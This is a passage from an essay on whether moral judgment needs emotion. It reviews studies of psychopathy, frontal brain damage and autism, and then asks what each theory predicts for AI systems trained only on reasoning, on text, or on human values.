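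The 2010 citalopram experiment was a small laboratory study. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) examined how such drugs affect people's willingness to inflict pain. A review, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, reports that drugs of this kind made people more averse to harm. That supports the proposed explanation, but it is not a replication, because choosing whether to inflict pain is a different task from judging a dilemma. *Normal Human Variation*, an article on moral enhancement, points out that the 2010 dilemmas concerned harm to an innocent person in cases where people often disagree about the right answer. Hardly anybody disputes the verdict on the carer, so we can't assume that citalopram would change anyone's mind about it.

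It is also uncertain whether citalopram worked by changing what people felt. According to *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, one hypothesis is that serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to turn out badly, and that people with lowered serotonin no longer do so. Citalopram might therefore have made people more reluctant to push the stranger without making the thought of pushing more upsetting. That would fit Crockett's later proposal that people store negative values for types of act.

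## Moral judgment when emotion is impaired

Some people have had unusual emotional responses since early childhood, and others lose some of their emotional responses through a brain injury in adulthood. Comparing the two groups can help show whether people need emotion for every moral judgment or only while learning to judge. The table shows what we would expect in each case.

| If people need affect... | Emotion impaired since early childhood | Emotion impaired only in adulthood |
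|---|---|---|
| for every moral judgment | Abnormal judgments | Abnormal judgments |
| only to learn moral judgment | Abnormal judgments | Normal judgments |
| for neither | Normal judgments | Normal judgments |

Real patients fit this table only roughly. No known condition removes emotion without affecting the rest of the mind, so abnormal judgments may have a cause other than the loss of emotion. Patients also still have some emotions, so even if they judge normally, someone with no emotions might not.

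### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that usually appears early in life. Clinicians diagnose it in prisoners with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score from interviews and official records. Some items concern shallow emotion, superficial charm and lack of remorse, while others concern impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and crime. A person can therefore score highly partly because of his past behaviour. Psychopathic traits also vary in degree among people who have never been to prison, and many researchers study them by giving questionnaires to students.

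To find out whether psychopaths understand right and wrong, psychologists used a test designed for children. In the *moral/conventional task*, an experimenter describes several acts, such as hitting another child or talking in class. She asks whether each act is wrong, how serious it is and why, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three say a teacher can make it acceptable to talk in class but not to hit someone. Psychologists call wrongs like talking in class conventional and wrongs like hitting moral. The carer's theft from her patient should count as a moral wrong, since most people would presumably still condemn it if the care agency allowed it.

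In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The other patients drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's suffering less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

The psychopaths in Blair's study said that even conventional wrongs, such as talking in class, would stay wrong if the teacher allowed them. Blair had expected the opposite mistake, that they would treat moral rules as conventions and say that hitting was fine with the teacher's permission. He suggested that they were exaggerating their respect for rules in the hope of being released. The other patients had the same motive, but they may have realised that nobody needs to take a rule about talking in class that seriously. Levy points out that the answers also fit another explanation, that psychopaths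 regard all rules as moral.

### How distress could teach morality

Blair traced the psychopaths' answers to a failure of learning. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission, and he proposed that human distress works similarly. On his theory, a child normally learns that hitting is wrong like this:

1. She hits her brother, and he cries.
2. His crying upsets her and makes her want to stop.
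3. After this has happened several times, the thought of hitting him is unpleasant even before he cries.
4. She comes to see hitting as bad whatever the teacher says, because a teacher's permission would not make it hurt any less.

Other people's distress affects psychopaths much less than it affects most people, so they do not learn from it that hitting is wrong. They can still learn from adults that hitting is against the rules, but they learn that talking in class is against the rules in the same way.

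This theory is close to the idea that people attach negative values to types of act, except that here the punishment is the victim's distress. It mainly concerns how people learn. Once the child dislikes the thought of hitting, she no longer needs to see anyone cry to be put off it. But on this theory affect also plays a part in her later judgments, since she condemns hitting partly because the thought of it upsets her.

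The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that this explains why people find some things bad, but not why they judge them *wrong*. An earthquake distresses its victims and a dentist may distress a child, but nobody concludes that either has done wrong. Nichols therefore added rules to the account, defining a moral norm as a rule against a type of act that people are already disposed to find upsetting. The dentist doesn't break such a rule. Talking in class does break a rule, but not a moral one, because it doesn't upset people.

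Nichols tested this with a rule that has feeling behind it but little to do with harm. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water and then drinks it. People tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, especially if they were easily disgusted. Rules about table manners are conventions, so strong feeling seems to make people treat a rule as independent of authority. This supports Nichols's account better than Blair's, because the spitting doesn't cause anyone the kind of suffering that Blair's mechanism responds to.

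In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols argues that rules and emotions contribute independently to moral judgment. If so, a society could in principle have strict rules about harmless acts and none about hitting, so the close match between rules and emotions needs explaining. He suggests that cultural evolution is part of the explanation, because rules against acts that upset people may be more likely to survive from one generation to the next.

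Nichols can explain how a psychopath knows that theft is forbidden without seeing it as different from a breach of etiquette. But his theory leaves some doubt about when the feeling has to occur. If the spitting guest seems especially wrong because the thought of him is disgusting at the moment of judgment, then a panel member who feels nothing late in the day would treat the carer's theft as a breach of convention. If the feeling only has to occur in childhood, she can classify the theft correctly from memory. A psychopath has presumably had weak responses to distress all his life, so his answers cannot show which version is true.

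### Repeating the test with psychopathic offenders

Researchers have only partly replicated Blair's result. Levy describes a study of young people in which those with high psychopathy scores could identify moral wrongs but did not reliably use permission as the test. Adults and adolescents also seem to make different mistakes. Psychopathic adults tend to call most acts forbidden, whereas adolescents tend to call most permissible, and it is hard to see why one emotional deficit would produce both patterns.

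In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of acts by whether each would be wrong even if there were no rule against it. They told the prisoners in advance that half of the acts would be, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. On this forced-choice test, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

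Levy objects that the new version tests something different. Blair asked people for their own view, while Aharoni and colleagues asked which acts *most people* would consider wrong without a rule. An anthropologist can answer the second kind of question about a society whose morality she rejects. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their task scores, as one might expect if some of them were working out the pattern from how other people talk. He also notes that prisoners who scored higher on emotional deficits did worse, although the total psychopathy score made no difference.

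Both versions therefore have a weakness. A psychopath may lie when researchers ask for his own opinion, and when they ask about other people's opinions, he may answer correctly without sharing them. The forced-choice result still shows that psychopathic offenders can learn which acts other people consider morally wrong, but it doesn't show whether they agree.

A psychopath who sincerely thought theft wrong but felt no reluctance to steal would be a counterexample to Hume's influence argument. Defenders of Hume usually reply that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Levy makes this reply testable, although it can look like a way of protecting the theory from any evidence. Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked the right questions and had no reason to impress anyone. If they still affirmed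 the rules, Hume's defenders would find the counterexample harder to answer.

### Whether the task tests moral judgment

Daniel Kelly and colleagues questioned the task in 2007. Earlier researchers had mostly described wrongs that children might commit at school, but Kelly's team asked adults about more serious harms. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor. People were much more willing to accept the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was normal practice at sea, than if it happened recently. They were also more willing to accept rough treatment of military trainees if the authorities allowed it. These people therefore treated the wrongness of a harmful act as depending on custom or authority.

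One could reply that these harms had a purpose, such as discipline or training, and that permission would make no difference to gratuitous cruelty. This is plausible, but anyone who accepts it must give up the simple rule that harmful acts are wrong regardless of what anyone says.

The features that supposedly mark moral wrongs also fail to occur together in some more ordinary cases. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts but is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers give up their right not to be punched. And someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them thinks that morality depends on an authority, but she can obviously make moral judgments.

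A psychopath who fails the task may therefore lack something narrower than moral judgment. Levy suggests that he does not appreciate that another person's suffering is itself a reason against an act. If so, he could still grasp other kinds of moral rule. In studies that ask which considerations people find morally relevant, people with more psychopathic traits generally show less concern about harm and fairness but nearly normal concern about authority, loyalty and purity, as Blair's mechanism would lead us to expect. However, at least one study has found reduced concern in all five areas.

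### Psychopaths and moral dilemmas

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 of Greene's moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. During a stress test, the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly in the psychopaths, but it did in both other groups. Yet all three groups judged the dilemmas similarly, approving of impersonal harms more often than personal ones. Cima and colleagues concluded that people do not need normal emotional processing to judge such dilemmas.

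The study was too small to support so strong a conclusion. It compared 14 psychopaths with 35 ordinary men, and the true difference between them would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The results also showed signs of a difference. In eleven of the personal dilemmas, the harm would benefit other people, and psychopaths approved of it more often than the other groups did in eight of these. In four, the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

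Their question was also "Would you X?", which concerns what someone would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this wording matters by asking 102 French students both whether they *would* sacrifice one person to save many and whether it would be *acceptable*. For every ten extra points on a scale of emotional and interpersonal psychopathic traits, the odds of saying "I would" were about 1.5 times as high. The odds of saying "it is acceptable" were only about 1.1 times as high, which was not a significant effect.

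This suggests that psychopathic traits affect what people are willing to do more than what they think is right. But the effect on choice was only just significant, and 91 of the students were women, whereas Cima's offenders were all men. This distinction also doesn't explain why Cima and colleagues found no difference. Tassy and colleagues thought the Dutch offenders had judged whether each act was moral, but Cima and colleagues describe asking them what they would do.

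Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and 0.10 with low scores on tests of moral reasoning like Kohlberg's. If both measures follow bell curves, the probability that the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people gives the more unusual answers is

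P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. With r = 0.16 this comes to about 55%, and with r = 0.10 to about 53%. A correlation of 0.16 is also far too small for a study of Cima's size to detect reliably.

The individual studies of moral reasoning differed even in the direction of the effect. One found that psychopaths gave more weight to self-interest, two found no significant relation, and an older one found that psychopaths reasoned at a higher level than other people. If an emotional deficit destroyed the ability to make moral judgments, results this weak and inconsistent would be very surprising.

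Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian answers to the dilemmas as unusual. By that standard, a utilitarian philosopher would also look abnormal, although nobody thinks she fails to understand morality. Psychopaths probably give these answers because they are less troubled by harming the person who has to die. As Gawronski and Ng point out, greater concern for saving lives is an unlikely explanation.

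The CNI model can distinguish between these explanations because it measures people's sensitivity to consequences and to norms separately. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski applied the model to 443 people and found that those with stronger psychopathic traits conformed less to moral norms. In *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*, Luke and Gawronski then asked whether such people know society's standards and reject them, or misjudge what the standards are. They compared what people found acceptable with what they thought society found acceptable. Psychopathic traits were related to differences in both kinds of judgment.

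This counts against the simple view that psychopaths know right from wrong and just don't care, but it does not contradict Aharoni's finding. The prisoners had to recognise familiar wrongs, while the dilemmas concern cases where people disagree and society's standard is much less clear. Someone might misjudge what society thinks about sacrificing a patient to stop an epidemic and still know that it condemns stealing.

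### Accidents and fear

Psychopaths' moral judgments might differ from other people's mainly when the victim's experience matters most. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 other offenders on stories about harm. The groups differed only in their judgments of accidents, which the psychopaths considered more permissible. In an accident the agent means no harm, so only the harm to the victim counts against her. If psychopaths respond little to the victim's suffering, they have less reason to blame the agent.

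A rationalist could respond that the psychopaths were right, since people who cause harm through an innocent mistake have done nothing wrong. Even if that is so, the psychopaths' leniency suggests that an emotional response to suffering normally makes people judge accidents more harshly, and that psychopaths condemn deliberate harm without relying much on that response.

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that earlier researchers asked about the wrong kind of harm. Psychopaths are particularly bad at recognising other people's fear, but most dilemmas concern injury and death, which anyone can learn are bad. Cardinale and Marsh asked 40 people how acceptable it would be to say things such as "You better watch your back." People with stronger psychopathic traits found frightening statements more acceptable (a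 correlation of 0.35). The correlation between these traits and caring less about harm in general was weak and not significant (0.13).

To compare fear and injury more directly, they then wrote dilemmas in which the victim was frightened, hurt, both or neither. They report that psychopathic traits again affected judgments about causing fear but made little difference to judgments about physical harm. The samples in the first two studies were small and came from a university and the surrounding community, so the results may not apply to psychopathic offenders. If they do, they are good evidence for the limited sentimentalist claim that people may need to be sensitive to fear to see what is wrong with frightening someone, but not to see what is wrong with injuring them.

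This would also help with the carer. Her patient is neither frightened nor hurt, so someone who responds only weakly to fear and distress might judge the carer much as others do, using what he knows about property and trust.

Researchers cannot simply attribute psychopaths' mistakes to missing emotion, because psychopaths also have problems with attention and learning, as May stresses. Levy adds that they have difficulty mentally revisiting their past and imagining their future, which could also interfere with learning about right and wrong. The weak correlations are more of a problem for the strongest sentimentalist claims than for rationalism, but evidence from people who retain some emotion cannot show what would happen to moral judgment without any.

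### Frontal damage in adults

Patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner underside of the frontal lobes, is damaged in adulthood offer a better way to separate learning from judging, because they have already had a normal moral education. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who lost tissue there during surgery for a tumour. Elliot remained intelligent, but he could no longer manage his time, he lost his job, and his relationships broke down. Damasio attributed this to a shortage of the gut feelings that normally help people settle on a choice. Patients like Elliot can usually still say what a person ought to do in a hypothetical situation.

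Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six such patients in 2007. The patients showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, but they answered most of the dilemmas normally. Like other people, they rejected harming someone for personal gain. They approved of harm more often than others did mainly in high-conflict dilemmas, such as whether to smother the crying baby to save the townspeople.

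Greene took this as evidence for his theory, since the damage would weaken the aversion to the harm. This evidence is better than his brain scans, because damage can show that an area contributes to a judgment, while a scan shows only that the area is active.

Cima and colleagues reasonably object that it is unclear why feeling less guilt or embarrassment would make someone approve of smothering a baby, and why, if it does, it does not also make them approve of harming people for gain. They suggest that some other process determines whether an act is wrong and that emotion adjusts how bad it seems. On this view, the patients still see smothering the baby as bad, but not bad enough to outweigh the deaths of everyone else.

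The patients also feel plenty of emotion in some situations. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers of money, even though rejecting an offer left them with nothing. Anger seems the most likely explanation. So one cannot describe them simply as people who reason without feeling.

Their difficulties also extend beyond harms that save lives. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues told patients about people who tried to hurt someone and failed, for example by putting sugar they thought was poison into someone's coffee. The patients judged these failed attempts more leniently than other people did. The researchers suggested that people normally respond emotionally to a harmful intention. Alternatively, the patients may have had difficulty giving weight to an intention that caused no harm.

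Even so, patients whose brain damage occurred in adulthood can condemn a wide range of wrongs. This is strong evidence against the claim that people need the missing emotions for every moral judgment, though a sample of six patients is too small to show how normal their judgments are overall. It is not evidence against developmental sentimentalism, because these patients had decades of normal emotion before the damage.

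### Frontal damage in childhood

Patients who suffer the same kind of damage in infancy are very rare, but they provide the most direct evidence about learning. Steven Anderson and colleagues described two of them in 1999. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes and had siblings who behaved normally. As young adults, both lied, stole and showed little or no guilt, and punishment had never changed their behaviour much.

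The two patients also gave much poorer reasons than patients injured as adults. On tests based on Kohlberg's dilemmas, they thought mainly about whether someone would get into trouble. If asked about the carer, one of them might have said that she should take the money only if she was sure she would get away with it. But someone can also condemn the carer for a childish reason, so a low reasoning score does not show that the patients' verdicts were abnormal.

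Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2014 by comparing the moral verdicts of a small group of people who had suffered ventromedial damage while growing up with those of patients injured as adults. Those with early damage were more likely to endorse breaking moral rules, or physically hurting others, for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected these selfish acts, as people without brain damage did.

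Damage to much the same area had different effects depending on when it happened, which is the pattern in the middle row of the table and what Nichols and Blair would predict. Patients injured as adults can still condemn a selfish act, while patients injured as children often cannot. Anyone who holds that people need affect for every moral judgment would have to explain the first finding, and anyone who thinks affect is unnecessary even for learning would have to explain the second.

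Rationalists have a plausible explanation for the second finding. The damaged area helps people learn from reward and punishment of every kind, and Anderson's patients also made poor decisions in a gambling task unrelated to morality. They might have failed to learn morality because they had difficulty learning from what happened to them. This explanation doesn't require special moral emotions. Sentimentalists can answer that children learn from punishment only because it feels bad, so this learning would itself depend on affect. That seems right, but it makes affect necessary for learning about gambling as well as about theft, and many rationalists would accept that.

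To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study children who respond normally to their own punishments but not to other people's distress. On Blair's theory, such children should learn to avoid losing money at cards but fail to see what is wrong with hurting someone. Anderson's patients had both problems, so their cases don't show which explanation is right.

Other things may also have gone wrong in these patients' upbringing. Parents treat a child differently after the child has lied and stolen for years, and a teenager in constant trouble may find friends who encourage it. The early and adult groups were both small, and no two injuries were alike. The contrast between the groups is still the best available reason to think that people need an intact affective system to *acquire* normal moral judgment, even if they can later make most judgments without much feeling.

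### Autism and moral concern

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people are a problem for anyone who traces psychopaths' failings to a lack of empathy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sentimentalists say that psychopaths fail as moral agents because they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also have difficulty with empathy.
3. But many autistic people care deeply about doing what is right.
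4. So a lack of empathy cannot by itself explain the psychopaths' failure.

Kennett relied largely on autistic people's own descriptions of their lives. Some described working out explicitly how to treat others, because they could not pick it up the way other people seemed to. She thought Kant explained this better than Hume. On her view, autistic people care about finding out what there is reason to do and acting on it, whereas psychopaths do not.

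The second step depends on what "empathy" means. Autistic people often find it hard to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, which is different from being unmoved once they know. Blair argued that psychopaths have the opposite problem, since they can often work out what their victims think but respond weakly to the victims' distress. He also found that autistic children, including those who had trouble understanding that other people can have false beliefs, could distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. If he is right, autistic people have the kind of empathy his theory requires, and Kennett's argument does not count against his theory. Her argument does refute the view that people must imagine themselves in another person's position to see that hurting that person is wrong, which is a problem for Adam Smith.

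Sentimentalists also reply that moral concern is itself a kind of affect. An autistic person distressed by an injustice is feeling something, even if she reached her view by applying a rule. Victoria McGeer suggested that some autistic people's moral concern comes from a strong feeling for order. Kennett can accept that the concern comes with feeling and still deny that the feeling is sympathy. Kennett's argument is therefore stronger against Hume, who based morality on sympathy, than against Prinz, who does not.

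The reply becomes too easy if every sort of concern counts as affect. Hume made a similar move when he called reason a calm passion. If a wish to act on good reasons counts as an emotion simply because it moves people, then Kant's theory would also count as sentimentalist. To avoid this, sentimentalists would have to show that moral concern weakens when people's emotional responses do. They cannot easily show this with research on autism, because autistic people differ greatly in how they experience emotion and many have strong feelings that they find hard to identify.

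In 2011 Joseph Moran and colleagues found that autistic adults blamed people more than other adults did for accidental harm, such as poisoning a friend by mistaking the poison for sugar. Psychopathic offenders judged accidents more leniently than other offenders did. People usually judge an accident by weighing the victim's suffering against the agent's innocent belief. Autistic adults seem to give less weight to the belief, and psychopaths to the suffering. When someone means to do harm and succeeds, intent and outcome both count against them, and both groups condemn the act much as other people do.

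## What each account predicts for an AI trained only to reason

Everyone in these studies had some emotions and had grown up among other people, so even the most severely affected patients cannot show how someone without either would judge. A machine might show this, because engineers can choose what it learns from, which nobody can do with a child. The accounts of human moral judgment lead to different expectations about what such a machine would get right.

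### Three training histories

A *reasoning-trained system* is an AI whose training rewards correct answers to checkable problems, such as proofs and computer programs, and does not train it on values. It may or may not also have learned from what people write. Including the systems that do train on values, there are three histories to consider:

1. *Reasoning only.* The system earns rewards for mathematics, code and games, and never encounters anything people have written about right and wrong.
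2. *Text first.* The system learns to predict human writing, including novels, court reports and advice columns, and then earns rewards for checkable reasoning.
3. *Value-trained.* The system has the text-first history and also trains on human ratings of its answers, or on written principles about how to behave.

Today's leading models are all value-trained. Fu describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4. OpenAI first trained the model on a vast amount of text, then on examples of good answers. People then compared the model's answers, a second model learned to predict which ones they would prefer, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to score highly with the second model. If a model like this condemns the carer who took her patient's money, that judgment may come from the people who rated its answers.

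DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, comes close to the text-first history. DeepSeek took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and code, without training it on human ratings. The model may still have learned from value-trained chatbots, because text from the internet now includes their answers.

The existing systems closest to an AI trained only to reason are much narrower. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and the language model in DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned entirely from computer-generated geometry proofs. Neither system could read a story about a carer, and nobody has published one that reasons well about the world in general without having learned from human writing. Predictions about an AI trained only to reason are therefore still thought experiments.

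### From theories of people to predictions about machines

Most of the predictions in the table are extrapolations, since these theories are about people. The entry for Nichols is based on his earlier theory, in which moral rules prohibit acts that people already find upsetting.

| Account | What moral competence requires | What a reasoning-only system would have | What a text-first system would have | What would count against the prediction |
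|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Sympathy, corrected from a common point of view | No sympathy and no knowledge of people | Good forecasts of what people would feel, but no concern of its own | A reasoning-only system that comes to care about people's losses |
| Nichols | Rules against acts that upset the learner | Neither the rules nor the upset | The rules, but only people's descriptions of the upset | A text-first system that can tell which wrongs permission would excuse in an invented society |
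| Haidt | Intuitions formed by evolution and by life in a culture | Reasoning with no intuitions to guide it | An imitation of people's intuitions, and increasingly skilful justifications | Reasoning practice that greatly improves verdicts on new cases |
| Greene | Aversions to types of act, and comparison of outcomes | Comparison of outcomes, once someone has said what they are worth | Traces of the aversions, which reasoning practice should help it override | Reasoning practice that makes answers no more utilitarian |
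| Kantian rationalism | Acting only on principles one could will everyone to follow | Possibly enough, if the system can choose its own principles | The same, with knowledge of people and their institutions | A rational agent that understands the carer's principle and sees nothing against it |
| May | Inference from beliefs about acts, minds and rules, probably with some goals | Inference, but no such beliefs | Nearly everything it needs for correct verdicts | A text-first system that knows the facts and reasons well but misjudges new moral cases |

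Someone would have to turn the carer case into a game to present it to a reasoning-only system. Suppose each player has a store of tokens, and a player can raise their own score by taking another's tokens without changing the other's score. A system that has learned to maximise its own score will take them. Hume would expect this because the system has no sympathy, and May would expect it because the system has no belief that the tokens belong to anyone. Comparing outcomes, which Greene attributes to controlled thinking, also favours taking the tokens, since one player gains and nobody's score falls.

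Kantians have more to explain. The system could work out that if every player took whatever it could, nobody would keep tokens in a store. But this affects its score only if the other players would copy it. A Kantian could say that maximising a score is different from choosing a principle, so the system does not yet have practical reason. That may be right, but if taking the tokens is enough to show that a system lacks practical reason, no result could count against the account. Kantians need an independent sign that a system has practical reason, such as the ability to question its own goals.

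A text-first system has read about many thefts, so on all six accounts we should expect it to condemn the carer. The accounts' predictions would differ only for an unfamiliar case. Suppose the carer records the patient's rambling stories and sells them, under an invented name, to a company that makes characters for video games. The patient loses nothing he had and never finds out.

On May's view, the system should work out that the patient trusted her and never agreed to the sale, and it should reach the same verdict whatever the wording. If Haidt is right about people and the system imitates them, its verdict should depend on whether the wording makes the sale sound like theft or like publishing, and it should give fluent reasons either way. On Greene's theory, more practice at reasoning should make the system more lenient, because nobody suffers. Nichols would expect it to find a rule about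 privacy but have trouble deciding whether the care agency's permission would make the sale acceptable. A Humean would expect it to predict most people's reactions reasonably well, but less well as cases became less like anything people have written about.

### What practice at reasoning leaves out

Practice at reasoning might not be enough for a machine to make moral judgments, even if people make them by reasoning. People who use reasoning to judge the carer already believe that the patient's loss matters. Rewarding a system for correct proofs cannot give it that belief, because a proof is correct whenever its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever they are.

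Suppose a system approves of an act if the following score is positive and condemns it if the score is negative:

S = G − wL

In the formula S = G − wL, G is what the agent gains, L is what the other person loses, and w is the weight the system gives to that loss. The carer takes £50, so G = 50. If L includes only losses the patient feels, then L = 0 and S = 50, so the system approves of the theft whatever the value of w. If L includes the money itself, then S = 50 − 50w, and the system condemns the theft only if w is greater than 1. Practice at arithmetic would help the system calculate S, but the system would not learn from it what to include in L or how large w should be.

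A system trained first on text can get its moral premises from what it reads, since nearly everyone who writes about theft assumes that the victim's loss matters. But people have also written in defence of slavery and of contempt for beggars. Later training that rewards checkable reasoning would not teach the system which of these premises to accept, because moral questions have no answer key. The system would probably adopt the assumptions most common in its text, or those suggested by the wording of a question.

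In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Jacob Sparks raises a similar worry about machines that learn to predict human moral judgments. Such machines would copy the views of imperfect people at a particular time, and might make those views harder to change. He also criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn what people prefer by observing them. Most people in some past societies preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or gender. A machine that learned those preferences perfectly would have determined what satisfied people, but not whether it was good.

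### Values that nobody feels

Sentimentalists need not conclude that a machine without feelings would fail. Many of their theories depend on what affect does, and something else might have the same effects. On the learning version of Greene's theory, a stored value puts people off pushing. AlphaZero also learns values for positions and uses them to choose its moves, presumably without feeling anything. A machine could learn a negative value for taking people's money in much the same way. On Blair's account, a child learns from her brother's crying, and designers could even imitate this by reducing the machine's reward whenever someone shows distress.

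In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler gives a reason to think that unfelt values could serve as desires. On a view she calls popular, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. A machine could likewise want to do what is right, believe that helping a stranger is right, and help for that reason.

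The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots need to respond appropriately to blame because they will sometimes make mistakes. A robot that lowered the value it assigned to whatever people blamed it for would be doing part of what guilt does in people.

A reasoning-trained system would not acquire such values unaided, though. Its rewards come from proofs and programs, so it learns the value of steps in them. Someone would have to decide that distress or blame should also affect its rewards, and it would then be a value-trained system. The text-first history is a harder case. To predict stories well, a system has to register that theft makes people angry, so it must hold a good deal of information about what people value. This information might influence its own choices or only its predictions of what people will say. We cannot tell which just from knowing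 how engineers trained it.

Critics can object that a learned value follows a stand-in for what matters. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) imagines a programmer who tries to stop a machine from causing suffering by programming it not to make people frown or cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine will eventually meet a case that no exception covers.

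The original carer case raises the same kind of problem. The patient never cries and nobody blames the carer, so a machine that had learned only from distress and blame would have no reason to avoid what she did. It might mainly learn to avoid detection. But parents also punish only the thefts they discover, and most children still come to think that secret theft is wrong. In people, an aversion can extend beyond the punishments that produced it. A sentimentalist might say that the child imagines how the victim would feel, and a rationalist might say that the child infers a rule about ownership. A machine would need some equivalent of one of these abilities.

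Sparks has a different objection. He thinks a moral judgment resembles a belief, because we try to get it right, and a desire, because it moves us. A machine's learned values have something of both, since they are predictions of reward that also guide what the machine does. But people can step back from what they want and ask whether it would be right to pursue it, and Sparks does not think that learned values let a machine do this.

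His objection shows that a learned value is not enough for moral judgment, but not that such a value could not replace affect. A child's aversion to pushing does not enable the child to question that aversion either. People must need some further ability to question their own feelings. Rationalists would say that this ability is reasoning, which a system trained to reason might have in abundance.

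Some sentimentalists would reject the substitute however good the machine's verdicts were. If a moral judgment consists of an emotion, as Prinz holds, and emotions have to be felt, then a machine that feels nothing makes no moral judgments. But it might still be competent, meaning that it reaches the right verdicts in new cases because of the facts that matter, whatever those verdicts are called. The other sentimentalist accounts don't rule this out, provided the machine learns its values from something more closely connected to people's interests than a score in mathematics.

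### Psychopaths and moral zombies

Véliz's main argument is about moral agency rather than correct verdicts. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a "moral zombie", which would give to charity and keep its promises but feel nothing, could be a moral agent. She thinks not, for roughly these reasons:

1. To act for moral reasons, one has to understand what it means to hurt someone.
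2. Nobody can understand this without knowing what pain feels like.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz calls her view Humean. She thinks people need some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour.

Véliz's examples include algorithms that help sell expensive and nearly worthless college courses by finding people who live in poor areas and have clicked on payday loan advertisements. These programs cannot wonder whether their task is wrong or leave for a more ethical job. She also says that people can reprogram an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but a user can now change a chatbot's answer by giving it a reason. Véliz could reply that the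 chatbot is responding to words and that the reason doesn't matter to it.

Véliz argues that greater intelligence alone would not enable algorithms to appreciate morality. She points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but, in her view, fail to appreciate morality because they lack emotions such as guilt and compassion. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, which may mean that people who feel less pain find it harder to appreciate the pain of others.

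Semler rejects the second premise. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Véliz would say that we can understand this because we have felt pain of some kind. Semler doubts that our own experience explains it, because having felt ordinary sadness is not enough to understand depression. She also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. It is hard to say what the zombie fails to understand, apart from how the harm felt. Semler admits that no existing creature has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative.

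The carer case favours Semler. The patient feels no pain, so knowing what pain is like helps little in seeing why the theft is wrong. A machine would have to understand ownership and trust, and it could learn about both from descriptions. Véliz's argument is more persuasive about cruelty. It is also more persuasive about who should be blamed than about who can reach the right verdict. One of her main concerns is that people who blame an algorithm for harm may excuse those who built it.

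The comparison with psychopaths is also less close than it seems. In the clinical studies, psychopathic traits were only weakly related to unusual moral judgments. Psychopaths also want things for themselves, such as money and status, which an AI trained only to reason need not want.

Semler mentions the philosopher Elisa Aaltola's distinction between *cognitive empathy*, which is working out what someone else feels, and *affective empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. In the clinical cases, people had one without the other. A text-first system might resemble psychopaths in being good at cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. If so, it should be unusually lenient about accidents and frightening remarks, as people with psychopathic traits tend to be, but judge theft mostly as other people do. If it judged accidents and frightening remarks normally but misjudged other things, we would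 learn little about it from the comparison with psychopaths.

### Whether machines can act for moral reasons

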